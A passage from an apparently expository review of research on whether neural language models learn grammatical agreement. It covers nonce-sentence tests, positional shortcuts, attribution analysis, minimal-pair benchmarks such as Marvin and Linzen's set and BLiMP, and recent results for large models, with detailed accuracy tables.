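| Italian | Nonce | 54.1 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 85.5 |
| English | Original (41 sentences) | 65.9 | 63.4 | 70.2 | 81.0 |
| English | Nonce | 42.5 | 43.4 | 58.2 | 74.1 |
| Hebrew | Original (373 sentences) | 67.8 | 72.1 | 90.9 | 94.7 |
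| Hebrew | Nonce | 63.1 | 61.7 | 77.5 | 80.8 |
| Russian | Original (442 sentences) | 60.2 | 73.5 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| Russian | Nonce | 54.0 | 56.8 | 85.7 | 88.8 |

The full LSTM's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on nonce sentences in Italian, English and Russian, and by 14 in Hebrew. It was still much more accurate than the 5-gram model, which did no better than the unigram baseline on these sentences. Most of the LSTM's accuracy therefore did not depend on familiar combinations of words.

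How much the LSTM's accuracy depended on long-distance memory varied by language. On nonce sentences, the full LSTM beat the 5-gram LSTM by 16 points in English and 7.5 in Italian, but by only about 3 in Hebrew and Russian. In Hebrew, an average of 3.6 words separated the two agreeing words, so a five-word window often includes both. The high Hebrew and Russian scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a network can track grammatical number over a long distance.

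The English average also combines two opposite changes. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement fell by 21 points, from 89.6 to 68.7 per cent, while accuracy on joined verbs rose from 67.5 to 82.5 per cent. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low score on the original joined verbs to ambiguous items such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" can be a noun parallel to "questions". The random replacements tended to remove such ambiguities. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement also fell by 21 points in Hebrew, but by less than one point in Italian.

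The English averages imply that about 25 of the 41 original sentences tested subject–verb agreement, and the nonce versions reuse the same structures. The English evidence is therefore thin for subject–verb agreement, the construction that started the debate, and the model got nearly a third of the nonce items wrong. The case for abstract grammatical knowledge is much stronger in Italian.

Gulordava and colleagues also found that, among the 68 LSTMs they trained for each language, those with lower perplexity were better at agreement, with correlations from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. They suggest that models naturally learn syntax as they get better at predicting words. The relationship seems to hold within one architecture but not across architectures. Kuncoro and colleagues tested a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which builds a phrase-structure tree as it generates words.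 It was better than an LSTM at agreement in sentences with several attractors, despite its higher perplexity (77.9 against 72.6).

### Italian speakers on the same sentences

A model's drop in accuracy on nonsense sentences is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate people are on them. Gulordava and colleagues therefore recruited native Italian speakers online and gave them all 119 original and 1,071 nonce sentences in Italian. Each participant read a sentence up to the target word and chose the more plausible of its singular and plural forms. The researchers mixed in an equal number of other sentences to make the agreement patterns less obvious, and excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the unambiguous control items wrong. They collected an average of 9.5 judgements per sentence.

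The speakers were right 94.5 per cent of the time on original sentences and 88.4 per cent on nonce sentences, compared with 92.1 and 85.5 per cent for the LSTM. Accuracy therefore fell by 6.1 points for the speakers and 6.6 for the LSTM when the sentences stopped making sense, so the LSTM's drop in Italian is not evidence that it relied on meaning more than people do. On nonce sentences with a clause between subject and verb, the LSTM and the speakers were almost equally accurate, at 92.5 and 92.3 per cent.

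Some errors by both people and the LSTM had more to do with the test items than with grammar. One nonce phrase translates as "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", and the test counts "pedestrian" as correct only if it agrees with "orchard". People and the LSTM both tended to choose the form that agrees with "rules", which is equally grammatical. Among nonce sentences, both scored lowest on this type of construction. In ordinary text, meaning usually shows which noun an adjective describes, so nonce sentences can be more ambiguous than their originals.

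Attractors also reduced accuracy for both the speakers and the LSTM, more so in nonce sentences. The LSTM was somewhat less accurate than the speakers, but its accuracy fell in a similar pattern as attractors were added. People were more likely to choose the correct form in sentences where the model preferred it by a wider margin.

There was no such comparison for English or Hebrew, where accuracy on subject–verb agreement fell most. An English speaker might also make mistakes on these items, but probably not on a third of them.

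### Later nonce and frequency tests of BERT

The later nonce tests mostly used BERT, a Transformer language model rather than an LSTM. BERT's representation of each word can draw directly on all the other words, without a memory passed from one word to the next, and BERT predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. Its results show what can go wrong with a nonce test, but not what an LSTM learned in 2018.

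Average accuracy over varied sentences can hide poor accuracy on the hard ones. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, generated 10,000 nonce sentences for each of several constructions, half singular and half plural, and made every noun between subject and verb an attractor. BERT did well on sentences without an attractor, such as "The window fails", but its accuracy fell close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing on sentences with one, such as "The gift in the origins reflects". It had been quite accurate on meaningful sentences with the same structures.

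Lasri and colleagues then replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. In sentences with attractors, replacing the verb or the words close to it could greatly reduce BERT's performance, while replacing the subject made little difference. They conclude that BERT's handling of attractors depends partly on particular word sequences, some of which it may have memorised. They did not test people on these sentences. Two of the nine sample sentences they print contain agreement errors. One marks "flows" as the correct verb for "The bombings that the tune picks". If the test set contains many such sentences, the scores for object relative clauses are too low. The samples for the other constructions with attractors look sound.

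Nonce sentences can also differ from natural ones in how frequent their words are. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia so that they could count how often each word appeared in its training data. They made 7.5 million nonce sentences by inserting random subjects and verbs into 56 real contexts, as in "The isometry in the gulf markets Santa Catalina island". BERT's error rate was 3.2 per cent on natural sentences and 16.8 per cent on nonce sentences.

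Unfamiliar subject–verb pairs explain little of this gap. On nonce sentences, BERT erred on 15.6 per cent of pairs that had occurred together in training and 17.6 per cent of those that had not. A system that only looked up known pairs would do no better than chance on the new ones. The relative frequency of the two verb forms mattered far more. BERT erred on 2.2 per cent of nonce sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and on 62.5 per cent when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. "Combat", for instance, is 102 times as common as "combats" because it is also a noun.

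To check that frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues removed all sentences containing 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back a controlled number of them, and trained new copies of BERT. Errors fell steadily as they raised the number of examples per verb form from 1 to 10,000. When they held the correct form's frequency constant and made the incorrect form more common, errors rose.

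They also trained diagnostic classifiers, which are simple models that read a property from a network's internal activity, to identify the number of subjects and verbs. The classifier often failed on rare verbs, which suggests that BERT had the agreement rule but had not learned which form was plural. For verbs whose competing form was much more common, the classifier did no worse than usual, yet BERT still chose the common form. In those cases, BERT's internal activity contained the number information, but the common form's frequency apparently overrode it.

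This gives another possible explanation for the drop in English accuracy in the study by Gulordava and colleagues. Their unigram baseline, which picks the more frequent form, was right on 65.9 per cent of original English sentences but only 42.5 per cent of nonce ones. In Italian, where the LSTM's subject–verb accuracy hardly changed, the baseline scored about 54 per cent on both. An LSTM with a frequency bias like BERT's would lose accuracy on the English nonce sentences even if it never used meaning.

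### The first-noun rule

None of these tests controlled for word position. Kuncoro and colleagues found that in the 2016 test set, the subject is also the first noun in about 80 per cent of the items with more than one attractor. In a typical hard item, such as "the keys to the cabinet in the hall", a network can succeed by storing the number of the first noun and ignoring later ones. This strategy works very well on the items that researchers had treated as the best evidence that networks use sentence structure, though it would be an odd one for the corpus as a whole.

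The rule fails when another noun precedes the subject, as in "In most houses the key to the cabinets in the bedrooms". The first noun, "houses", is plural, but the verb has to be "is".

A network that always made the verb agree with the first noun would err on at most about 20 per cent of the items with several attractors. The actual figure would be lower, because some first nouns that are not the subject have the same number as the subject. If half of them did, this first-noun rule would err on about 10 per cent. The best LSTM of Kuncoro and colleagues, with 350 units, erred on about 6.8 per cent of the items with two to four attractors, which is better than the rule, though perhaps not by much. Their 50-unit LSTM erred on about 18 per cent of the same items, so the rule would have done at least about as well.

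A network that beats the first-noun rule may still use it, following the first noun by default and correcting some of the mistakes with other cues. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore added a control condition that broke the correlation between the first noun and the subject. They concluded that this correlation had confounded the LSTM's results, and that part of its success came from position rather than structure. They tested the RNNG with the same control, and argue from the comparison that such tests can separate models with the correct generalisation from those that overfit to surface cues. This implies that the RNNG held up better. They also thought the confound was much less likely to affect experiments with people.

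### Four surface rules in French

In *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) extended the idea from one rule to four. They studied agreement between a French past participle and a preceding object. In "les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" ("the offers that the directors have accepted"), the participle "acceptées" ends in "-s" because "offres" is plural. The noun that controls the ending is never next to the participle, which makes this harder than most subject–verb agreement.

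They extracted about 68,500 examples from French books and scored four rules that take no account of structure:

| The participle agrees with | Correct |
|---|---|
| The first noun | 69.5% |
| The last noun | 88.6% |
| The last word that shows number | 60.3% |
| The more common number among the preceding words | 70.0% |

An LSTM language model trained on French Wikipedia was right 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for the last-noun rule. The rule probably does so well because the subject of the relative clause is often a pronoun, as in "que j'ai acceptées", which leaves the object as the last noun. A Transformer that, like the LSTM, read only the preceding words scored 93.5 per cent.

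Li and colleagues then sorted the sentences by how many of the four rules give the correct form. All four fail on "le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("the number of offers that the director has accepted"), where "offres" is the only plural word before the participle. To find out how much word order mattered, they also tested both models with the words before the participle in random order.

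| Rules that work | Sentences | LSTM | LSTM, random order | Transformer | Transformer, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4% | 87.0% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 73.6% | 95.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 52.0% | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 35.3% | 84.2% | 37.4% |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9% | 30.2% | 74.1% | 32.6% |

On sentences where no rule gives the right answer, the LSTM did worse than guessing, and the correct word order improved its accuracy by less than 5 points. Word order improved the Transformer's accuracy on the same sentences by more than 41 points. The LSTM gained about 20 points from word order on sentences where one rule works, but a network that had learned to copy the last noun's number would benefit too.

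The LSTM's accuracy depended little on meaning. It scored 78.1 per cent on nonce versions of the sentences, less than 3 points below its original score. However, a network can do well on nonce sentences and still depend on surface patterns.

The LSTM was also strongly biased towards the singular, which in French is the unmarked and more common form of the participle. It was right on 96.4 per cent of singular items and 51.6 per cent of plural ones. When Li and colleagues reversed the number of every object and participle, so that most items became plural, its accuracy fell from 80.8 to 59.8 per cent. They had no clear explanation for the size of this drop. The larger share of plural items accounts for much of it, since the original singular and plural scores would give about 67 per cent on the reversed set.

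The French LSTM may therefore have failed because plural participles after an object are uncommon in its training text, rather than because LSTMs cannot represent the structure. English subject–verb agreement provides far more examples to learn from, so the French result does not directly apply to it. The result does show that 80 per cent accuracy can mean very little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the obvious rules on the same items.

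### Tracing the verb choice to individual words

Behavioural controls rule out one shortcut at a time. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, instead measured how much each word contributed to the choice of verb. Hao analysed the best English LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the difference between two scores,

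Δ = y(are) − y(is)

where y is the raw score that the network gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. The method then works backwards and divides this difference among the words. At each cell state, which is the sum of an old memory and a new contribution, the share for the new contribution is

iₜC̃ₜ / (fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜC̃ₜ)

If the old memory supplies 0.6 and the new contribution 0.3, two-thirds of the credit goes to earlier steps. The remaining third goes to the current step, where the method divides it between the word itself and the network's previous output. The final scores of all the words, plus a remainder for the network's constant terms, add up to Δ. A word's score is positive if it favoured the correct form and negative if it worked against it.

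Hao applied this to template-based sentences from Marvin and Linzen's *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018). The table shows five of the ten sentence types. Its middle columns give the share of items in which the subject, or the other noun, had the largest score of any word, ignoring sign.

| Words before the verb (subject in bold) | Accuracy | Subject largest | Other noun largest | Accuracy with "the" in lower case |
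|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanic said the **manager** | 96% | 55% | 11% | 100% |
| The manager that the **skater** | 90% | 54% | 23% | 90% |
| The **surgeon** in front of the ministers | 84% | 32% | 28% | 65% |
| The **customer** that hates the dancer | 87% | 46% | 21% | 68% |
| The **officers** that the parents hate | 69% | 16% | 22% | 59% |

The subject is the second noun in the first two types and the first noun in the others. A first-noun rule fails on the first two types and a last-noun rule fails on the next two, so no rule based on a fixed position can produce high accuracy on all four. Across all ten types, accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 with how often the subject had the largest score. Hao concludes that the network succeeds by matching verbs with their subjects rather than through spurious correlations.

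That conclusion seems too strong, because a correlation over ten sentence types is modest evidence and the last column of the table points to a positional cue. When the sentences began with "the" instead of "The", accuracy fell by 19 points on both types in which the subject comes first and is followed by a phrase or clause without its own subject. Hao suggests that the capital letter helps because "The" occurs almost only at the start of a sentence and so signals which noun is likely to be the subject. This fits Kuncoro and colleagues' finding that LSTMs use the first noun. A lower-case opening is also unusual input for a network trained on ordinary text, so some of the drop may come from the network failing to recognize where the sentence began.

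In these scores, "the" often received about as much credit as the noun after it, or more, although it has the same form in the singular and the plural. Hao interprets "the" as adjusting the strength of the noun's contribution, but the result is a reason not to treat each score as a direct measure of where the network got the number.

Other errors came from the verb "like". The network tended to choose it over "likes" even with a singular subject, presumably because "like" is also a preposition, a noun and an adjective. Excluding items with this verb raised accuracy on sentences such as "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is" from 81 to 95 per cent. In sentences with two joined verbs, the network got much of its information from the first verb, which is a sound strategy because both verbs agree with the same subject.

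Jumelet and colleagues, in *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), had applied another attribution method to the same LSTM and obtained similar results with the large Google model. According to the summary in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021), they found that the LSTM has a strong default bias for singular verbs. Such a default is compatible with tracking structure, because a network that predicts a singular verb unless it has stored a plural subject still needs to distinguish a plural subject from a plural attractor. But the default makes a correct singular verb weaker evidence of tracking structure than a correct plural one.

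The network failed most clearly on object relative clauses, such as "The officers that the parents hate". Its accuracy was 69 per cent with "that" and 57 per cent without it, and "parents" and "hate" together outweighed the true subject. Hao concludes that the network cannot handle this construction and that its small advantage over guessing comes from a shortcut. Yet it did fairly well when many words separated the subject and verb, which suggests that nested clauses are harder for it than distance alone.

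## Constructed sentence pairs that isolate one construction

Hao's sentences came from a test set that Marvin and Linzen built in 2018. Their method, targeted syntactic evaluation, tests a language model on sentences written to isolate one grammatical construction. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* reported much worse results for LSTMs than the corpus studies did. In sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", an LSTM language model did no better than chance at choosing between "swims" and "swim".

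### From corpus sentences to templates

Difficult constructions are rare in ordinary text, and researchers need to know a sentence's structure to find them. Automatic parsers make more mistakes as constructions get more complex, and hand-annotated treebanks are small. Gulordava and colleagues found only 41 suitable sentences in their English treebank. Natural sentences also contain confounds. For example, the subject tends to be the first noun.

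Marvin and Linzen therefore generated their sentences from templates. The template for simple agreement consists of "the", a subject and a verb, with lists of words for each position:

the + {author, pilot, surgeon, …} + {laughs, smiles, is tall, …}

A program generates every combination the templates allow and pairs each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". These are called minimal pairs because the two sentences differ only in the feature that makes one ungrammatical. The set has about 350,000 pairs. The sentences are plainer than natural ones, but they are not nonsensical like nonce sentences, because separate templates for people and things prevent combinations like "the apple laughs".

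Templates also allow a balanced design. For "The farmer near the parents smiles", the set includes all four combinations of singular and plural nouns in equal numbers. A model that matches the verb to the last noun gets exactly half of these items right. Matching the verb to the first noun gets all of them right, but only half of the items like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the subject of "smiles" is the second noun.

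The test is less varied than its number of pairs suggests. Each template with a person as subject uses ten subject nouns and, in most cases, seven verbs, so a problem with one verb can affect a seventh of the items. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) reports that the test's whole vocabulary has fewer than 200 words.

### Whole-sentence scoring

Marvin and Linzen scored whole sentences rather than just the verb because they also wanted to test constructions in which the two sentences differ before the critical word. For example, "ever" is a negative polarity item, which roughly means that it needs a negative expression in the right structural position. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The sentences differ at the first word, but the second only becomes ungrammatical at "ever".

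Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain when such a comparison is sound. They treat a sentence as the expression of a message m, which a speaker produces either correctly or, with a small probability ε, with an error. If there are K possible errors, the probabilities of the correct sentence and of one version with a single error are approximately

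P(correct) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(with error) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε, which is large, and the probability of the message cancels out. If the two sentences express different messages, the message probabilities do not cancel, and an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one because its message is likelier. GPT-2, for instance, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

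The agreement pairs meet this standard, since "The author laughs" and "The author laugh" have the same evident meaning. The pairs with "no" and "most" don't meet it, because the claim about students differs between the two sentences.

### Results for the LSTM, the n-gram model and people

Marvin and Linzen used three models. The first was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on the same Wikipedia text and with the same settings that Gulordava's group used. The second was an LSTM that also learned to predict each word's detailed grammatical tag, which describes how the word combines with its neighbours, using extra training data from a corpus with such tags. The third was a 5-gram model.

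They also recruited 100 people online and excluded 16 who made more than one error on ten simple agreement pairs. Participants saw both sentences of a pair and chose the more acceptable one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices and shows the tested word in bold.

| Construction and example | LSTM | LSTM with tags | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | | | | |
| Simple: The author **laughs** | 94 | 100 | 79 | 96 |
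| After another clause begins: The bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 99 | 93 | 79 | 93 |
| Joined verbs, short: The senator smiles and **laughs** | 90 | 90 | 51 | 94 |
| Joined verbs, long: The manager writes in a journal every day and **likes** … | 61 | 81 | 50 | 82 |
| Across a prepositional phrase: The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 57 | 69 | 50 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause: The officers that love the skater **smile** | 56 | 74 | 50 | 88 |
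| Across an object relative clause: The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 50 | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| The same without "that" | 52 | 52 | 50 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause: The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 84 | 89 | 50 | 78 |
| The same without "that" | 71 | 81 | 50 | 79 |
| **Reflexives** | | | | |
| Simple: The senators embarrassed **themselves** | 83 | 86 | 50 | 96 |
| After another clause begins: The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed **himself** | 86 | 83 | 50 | 91 |
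| Across a relative clause: The manager that the architects like doubted **himself** | 55 | 56 | 50 | 87 |
| **Negative polarity items** | | | | |
| Simple: **No** students have ever lived here | 40 | 48 | 6 | 98 |
| Across a relative clause: **No** authors that the security guards like have ever been famous | 41 | 73 | 60 | 81 |

The LSTM was accurate when the subject stood next to its verb, even if another noun came first. It scored 99 per cent on sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the first-noun rule would score 50. When a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb, its accuracy dropped to 50–57 per cent. People also did worse on these sentences but still scored at least 82 per cent.

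Training on grammatical tags raised accuracy by 12 points when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, and by 18 points when a subject relative clause did. It helped less with object relative clauses, and not at all when "that" was missing from them. It also improved the prediction of ordinary text, lowering perplexity from 78.65 to 61.10. The 5-gram model had the highest perplexity, 157.5, so perplexity ranked the three models much as the agreement scores did.

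### Object relative clauses by singular and plural

An average accuracy of 50 per cent could mean that the LSTM guessed on every item or that opposite tendencies cancelled out. Results for each combination of singular and plural can distinguish these possibilities. The table covers sentences with "that" and a person as the main subject. Marvin and Linzen give the accuracies, and the share of singular choices follows from them. For example, if the model is right on 18 per cent of items that need a plural verb, it chose the singular on the other 82 per cent.

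| Words before the verb | Correct form | LSTM correct | LSTM chose singular | People correct | People chose singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes | laughs | 83% | 83% | 96% | 96% |
| The author that the ministers like | laughs | 51% | 51% | 90% | 90% |
| The authors that the minister likes | laugh | 18% | 82% | 77% | 23% |
| The authors that the ministers like | laugh | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

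The number of the true subject had practically no effect on the LSTM. Changing "author" to "authors" moved the share of singular choices from 83 to 82 per cent when the other noun was "minister", and from 51 to 50 per cent when it was "ministers". Changing "minister" to "ministers", which should not matter, reduced the share by 32 points. For people, changing the number of the true subject moved the share by at least 70 points, and changing that of the other noun moved it by at most 6.

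Attraction, in which an intervening noun influences the verb's number, and a default bias toward the singular therefore account for the LSTM's scores. The singular bias explains why the model chose a singular verb half the time even when both nouns were plural. Both tendencies favour the correct verb in "The author that the minister likes laughs" but the wrong one in "The authors that the minister likes laugh", where accuracy falls to 18 per cent. Marvin and Linzen note that young children also default to singular verbs.

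The LSTM did not prefer the singular in every construction. Across a prepositional phrase, attraction was much stronger, and the LSTM was right on only 8 per cent of items like "the author next to the security guards smiles" and 33 per cent of items like "the authors next to the security guard smile". When the two nouns had the same number, it was right on 85 per cent of singular items and at least 98 per cent of plural ones. These results are close to what the last-noun rule would produce. The results across subject relative clauses were similar.

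Training on tags weakened the singular preference but not the attraction. The second LSTM scored 77 per cent when both nouns were singular and 73 per cent when both were plural, but 30 per cent on sentences like "The author that the ministers like laughs". For sentences like "The authors that the minister likes laugh", the main text gives 53 per cent and the supplement gives 36, but only 36 fits the reported average for the construction.

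On verbs inside the relative clause, the LSTM scored 84 per cent and people scored 78. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the subject of "love" is right next to it, and the noun that might interfere, "farmer", comes earlier. Marvin and Linzen infer that nearness determines which nouns interfere for the LSTM, while people seem to confuse the two subjects because their grammatical roles are similar. Word frequency may have helped the LSTM with plural verbs in this position, because the four verbs used, "like", "admire", "hate" and "love", have plural forms that are also infinitives. When "that" was omitted, the LSTM got 91 to 98 per cent of plural verbs right but only 42 to 51 per cent of singular ones.

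### Reflexives and negative polarity items

A reflexive pronoun such as "himself" has to match a noun in its own clause. In "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself", that noun is "pilot", so "themselves" would be wrong. The LSTM scored 83 per cent on the simplest reflexive sentences, 11 points below its score on simple agreement, although the relevant noun was only two words back.

The low score seems to be due to individual pronouns. On the simple sentences, the LSTM trained with tags was always right with "himself" and "themselves" but scored 49 per cent with "herself". Marvin and Linzen suggest that "herself" may be too rare for the network to learn its number well, or that gender bias makes the network less likely to connect it with words such as "surgeon". In either case, the low score is weak evidence about whether the network can identify the noun a reflexive refers to.

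The errors across a relative clause do look like attraction. The original LSTM was right on 10 per cent of items like "the author that the security guards like injured himself", compared with 82 per cent when "guard" was singular.

The results for "ever" are the hardest to interpret. The 5-gram model gave the wrong sentence the higher probability 94 per cent of the time in the simple condition, apparently because "most students" is more frequent than "no students". In the longer sentences it scored 60 per cent, because sequences such as "that the" are more frequent than "that no". Word-by-word plots suggest that the LSTM gave "ever" different probabilities in the two contexts, but this difference was too small to offset the difference earlier in the sentence. The LSTM's score of 40 per cent therefore does not show that it lacked the rule.

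Later work confirms that this problem is general. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual set of minimal pairs for words like "ever", measures how well an n-gram model can solve each pair. This measure predicted the scores of 14 language models better than any other factor examined.

### Why the scores are lower than on nonce sentences

The English LSTMs of Gulordava and colleagues scored 81 per cent on original sentences and 74 per cent on nonce sentences. Those networks had the same design and training text as Marvin and Linzen's, so the difference in results is likely due to the tests. Marvin and Linzen think their sentences were probably syntactically harder than those in a small treebank.

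Part of the gap arises because the 74 per cent average includes sentences with verbs joined by a conjunction. The nonce score for subject–verb agreement alone was 69 per cent, which is still 12 points above the constructed-sentence score across a prepositional phrase and 19 points above the score across an object relative clause.

The proportion of items with attractors also affects the overall score. In the constructed sentences, half of the items with an intervening noun contain an attractor. Across a prepositional phrase, the LSTM was right on about 92 per cent of the items without an attractor and 23 per cent of those with one. If only a quarter of the items had contained attractors, the same model would have scored about 75 per cent. But the proportion does not explain why the model did so badly on the attractor items themselves, when Kuncoro and colleagues' best LSTM was right on 97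 per cent of Wikipedia sentences with one attractor.

Rare verbs may contribute to the errors, but they cannot be the main cause. On simple agreement, the LSTM was always right with "is" and "are" but scored only 60 per cent with "swims". Marvin and Linzen suspect an effect of frequency, though a preliminary attempt to correct for it did not significantly improve the results. However, at least four of the seven verb phrases in each template use "is" or "are". A model that always got these right and guessed on the rest would score about 79 per cent, far above the LSTM's 57 per cent across a prepositional phrase.

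Scoring whole sentences probably lowered the results somewhat. According to Marvin and Linzen, their plots for object relative clauses show that the LSTM typically gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, despite its poor score on whole sentences. In many pairs, the LSTM must then have given the words after the verb, or the end of the sentence, a higher probability in the ungrammatical version.

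Hao's results on sentences from the same templates, scored at the verb, allow a rough comparison:

| Agreement across | Marvin and Linzen, whole sentence | Hao, at the verb, "the" | Hao, at the verb, "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 57% | 65% | 84% |
| Subject relative clause | 56% | 68% | 87% |
| Object relative clause | 50% | 59% | 69% |

Scores are 8 to 12 points higher when measured at the verb, even without the capital letter as a cue. The templates in Marvin and Linzen's supplement are in lower case, so their LSTM may have lacked that cue too. Hao used a different trained copy of the network and perhaps a different selection of items, so these differences are only a rough guide.

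Whole-sentence scoring does not always produce poor results. Warstadt and colleagues used it to test an LSTM from Gulordava's group on a new set of agreement pairs. The model's accuracy was 80.1 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for individual people. Other scoring methods they tried on their benchmark did not give drastically different results. The test is easier, though, because only two of its six agreement sets contain a distracting noun.

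The low scores on the constructed sentence pairs seem to come mainly from the many attractors. The scoring method also seems to lower the scores, and the lower-case sentence openings may too. Object relative clauses remain difficult under every scoring method.

### How the choice of verbs changes the score

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that a short list of verbs can show neither whether a model applies the agreement rule regardless of the verb nor whether the verbs it is likely to produce have the correct form.

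Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. On a test that uses only "be", the model scores 100 per cent. If the test counts "be" and "exist" equally, the model scores 50 per cent, because it gives "exists" a higher probability than "exist". Sampling from these four words according to their probabilities produces a correct form 70 per cent of the time.

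Newman and colleagues calculate the last of these as

Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(incorrect form)]

where each sum runs over all the verbs in the list. They compiled a list of 3,562 verbs and used those whose singular and plural forms were both single items in a model's vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265. They then put these verbs into Marvin and Linzen's templates and into agreement pairs from BLiMP. They did not test LSTMs, but one of their models, GPT-2, also reads from left to right:

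| GPT-2 on agreement | Original verbs | Many verbs, counted equally | Many verbs, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| After another clause begins | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 97% | 77% | 82% |
| Across an object relative clause | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 91% | 75% | 82% |

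Counting many verbs equally lowered every score in the table by 10 to 24 points, so the original verbs had made GPT-2's command of the rule look more general than it was. Some of the drop is an artefact, because some verb forms scored as incorrect can also be nouns. "The officer experience", for example, could continue "is overwhelming". This ambiguity mostly affects sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject, and it does not arise when a phrase or clause separates them.

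The models were much more accurate on verbs to which they assigned a high probability in context. On object relative clauses, BERT produced the correct form 97 per cent of the time when choosing from the most probable 60 per cent of its predictions, and 91 per cent of the time when choosing from all of them. Its accuracy fell below 80 per cent on very improbable verbs.

A short list of test verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In "The senators that the skater … are young", BERT preferred "like" to "likes" and so failed on one of the three test verbs, but its most probable verbs, such as "meets", "encounters" and "sees", were all correct. The LSTM's 60 per cent on "swims" may therefore be a poor guide to the sentences it would normally produce, though it is evidence that the model has not learned a fully general rule.

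### BLiMP and the scores of current models

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is the standard successor to Marvin and Linzen's test. Warstadt and colleagues wrote templates for 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar with a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. They scored whole sentences and had about 20 people judge five pairs from each set.

The LSTM from Gulordava's group scored 69.8 per cent overall on BLiMP, compared with 81.5 for GPT-2 and 88.6 for individual people. Subject–verb agreement was among the LSTM's better results, at 80.1 per cent, while it scored 51.7 on negative polarity items. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for their implausible meanings and lack of structural variety.

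Current models do very well on BLiMP when they choose between the two sentences directly. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna the 348 pairs that people had judged. The models agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95 per cent of them, slightly more often than panels of five people did. Ten smaller open models, scored by sentence probability, were right on 66 to 83 per cent. The official answer lacked majority support among the judges on 5.5 per cent of the pairs, so a perfect score would not be meaningful.

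Language models now get agreement right in nearly all ordinary English sentences. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a set of more than 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages, by changing a verb form in treebank sentences. They first checked in the treebanks that each language requires agreement. Turkish verbs, for instance, are usually singular even after a plural subject, so a singular verb there is not an error. The largest models of each family scored between 96 and 99.5 per cent in English. The best average over all languages was 90.2 per cent, with lower scores in languages that have little text online. Small models trained on a single language beat all the large ones in 14 languages.

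In Jumelet and colleagues' analysis of the best models, attractors still reduced the margin by which a model preferred the correct sentence, but the distance between subject and verb did not.

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) measured this effect on BLiMP and on new versions with common, rare and very rare words. Seven open models averaged 79.7 per cent on the original benchmark. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points between the versions with common and very rare words, and agreement generally held up well. But an attractor inside a relative clause reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 22 points in the original sentences. The reduction was smaller with very rare words, at 17 points, perhaps because a familiar sequence like "sergeants have" makes a model more likely to choose the wrong verb.

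This attractor effect shrank from 22 points to 4 when White and Arase placed the statement "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each original sentence. The capital letter in Hao's experiment had a similar effect on the LSTM. A poor score on an isolated sentence can therefore partly reflect the lack of a normal beginning, in both old and new models.

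## Experiments that change the network, the language or the training text

An LSTM that fails on "The farmer that the parents love swims" may have the wrong design for the task, or its training text may have contained too few sentences of this kind. Tests on one finished network cannot separate these explanations, so researchers train several networks that differ in design, language or training text and compare their results. These comparisons can also reveal a network's inductive bias, its tendency to favour one rule over another when the training text fits both.

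### How an RNNG builds a sentence

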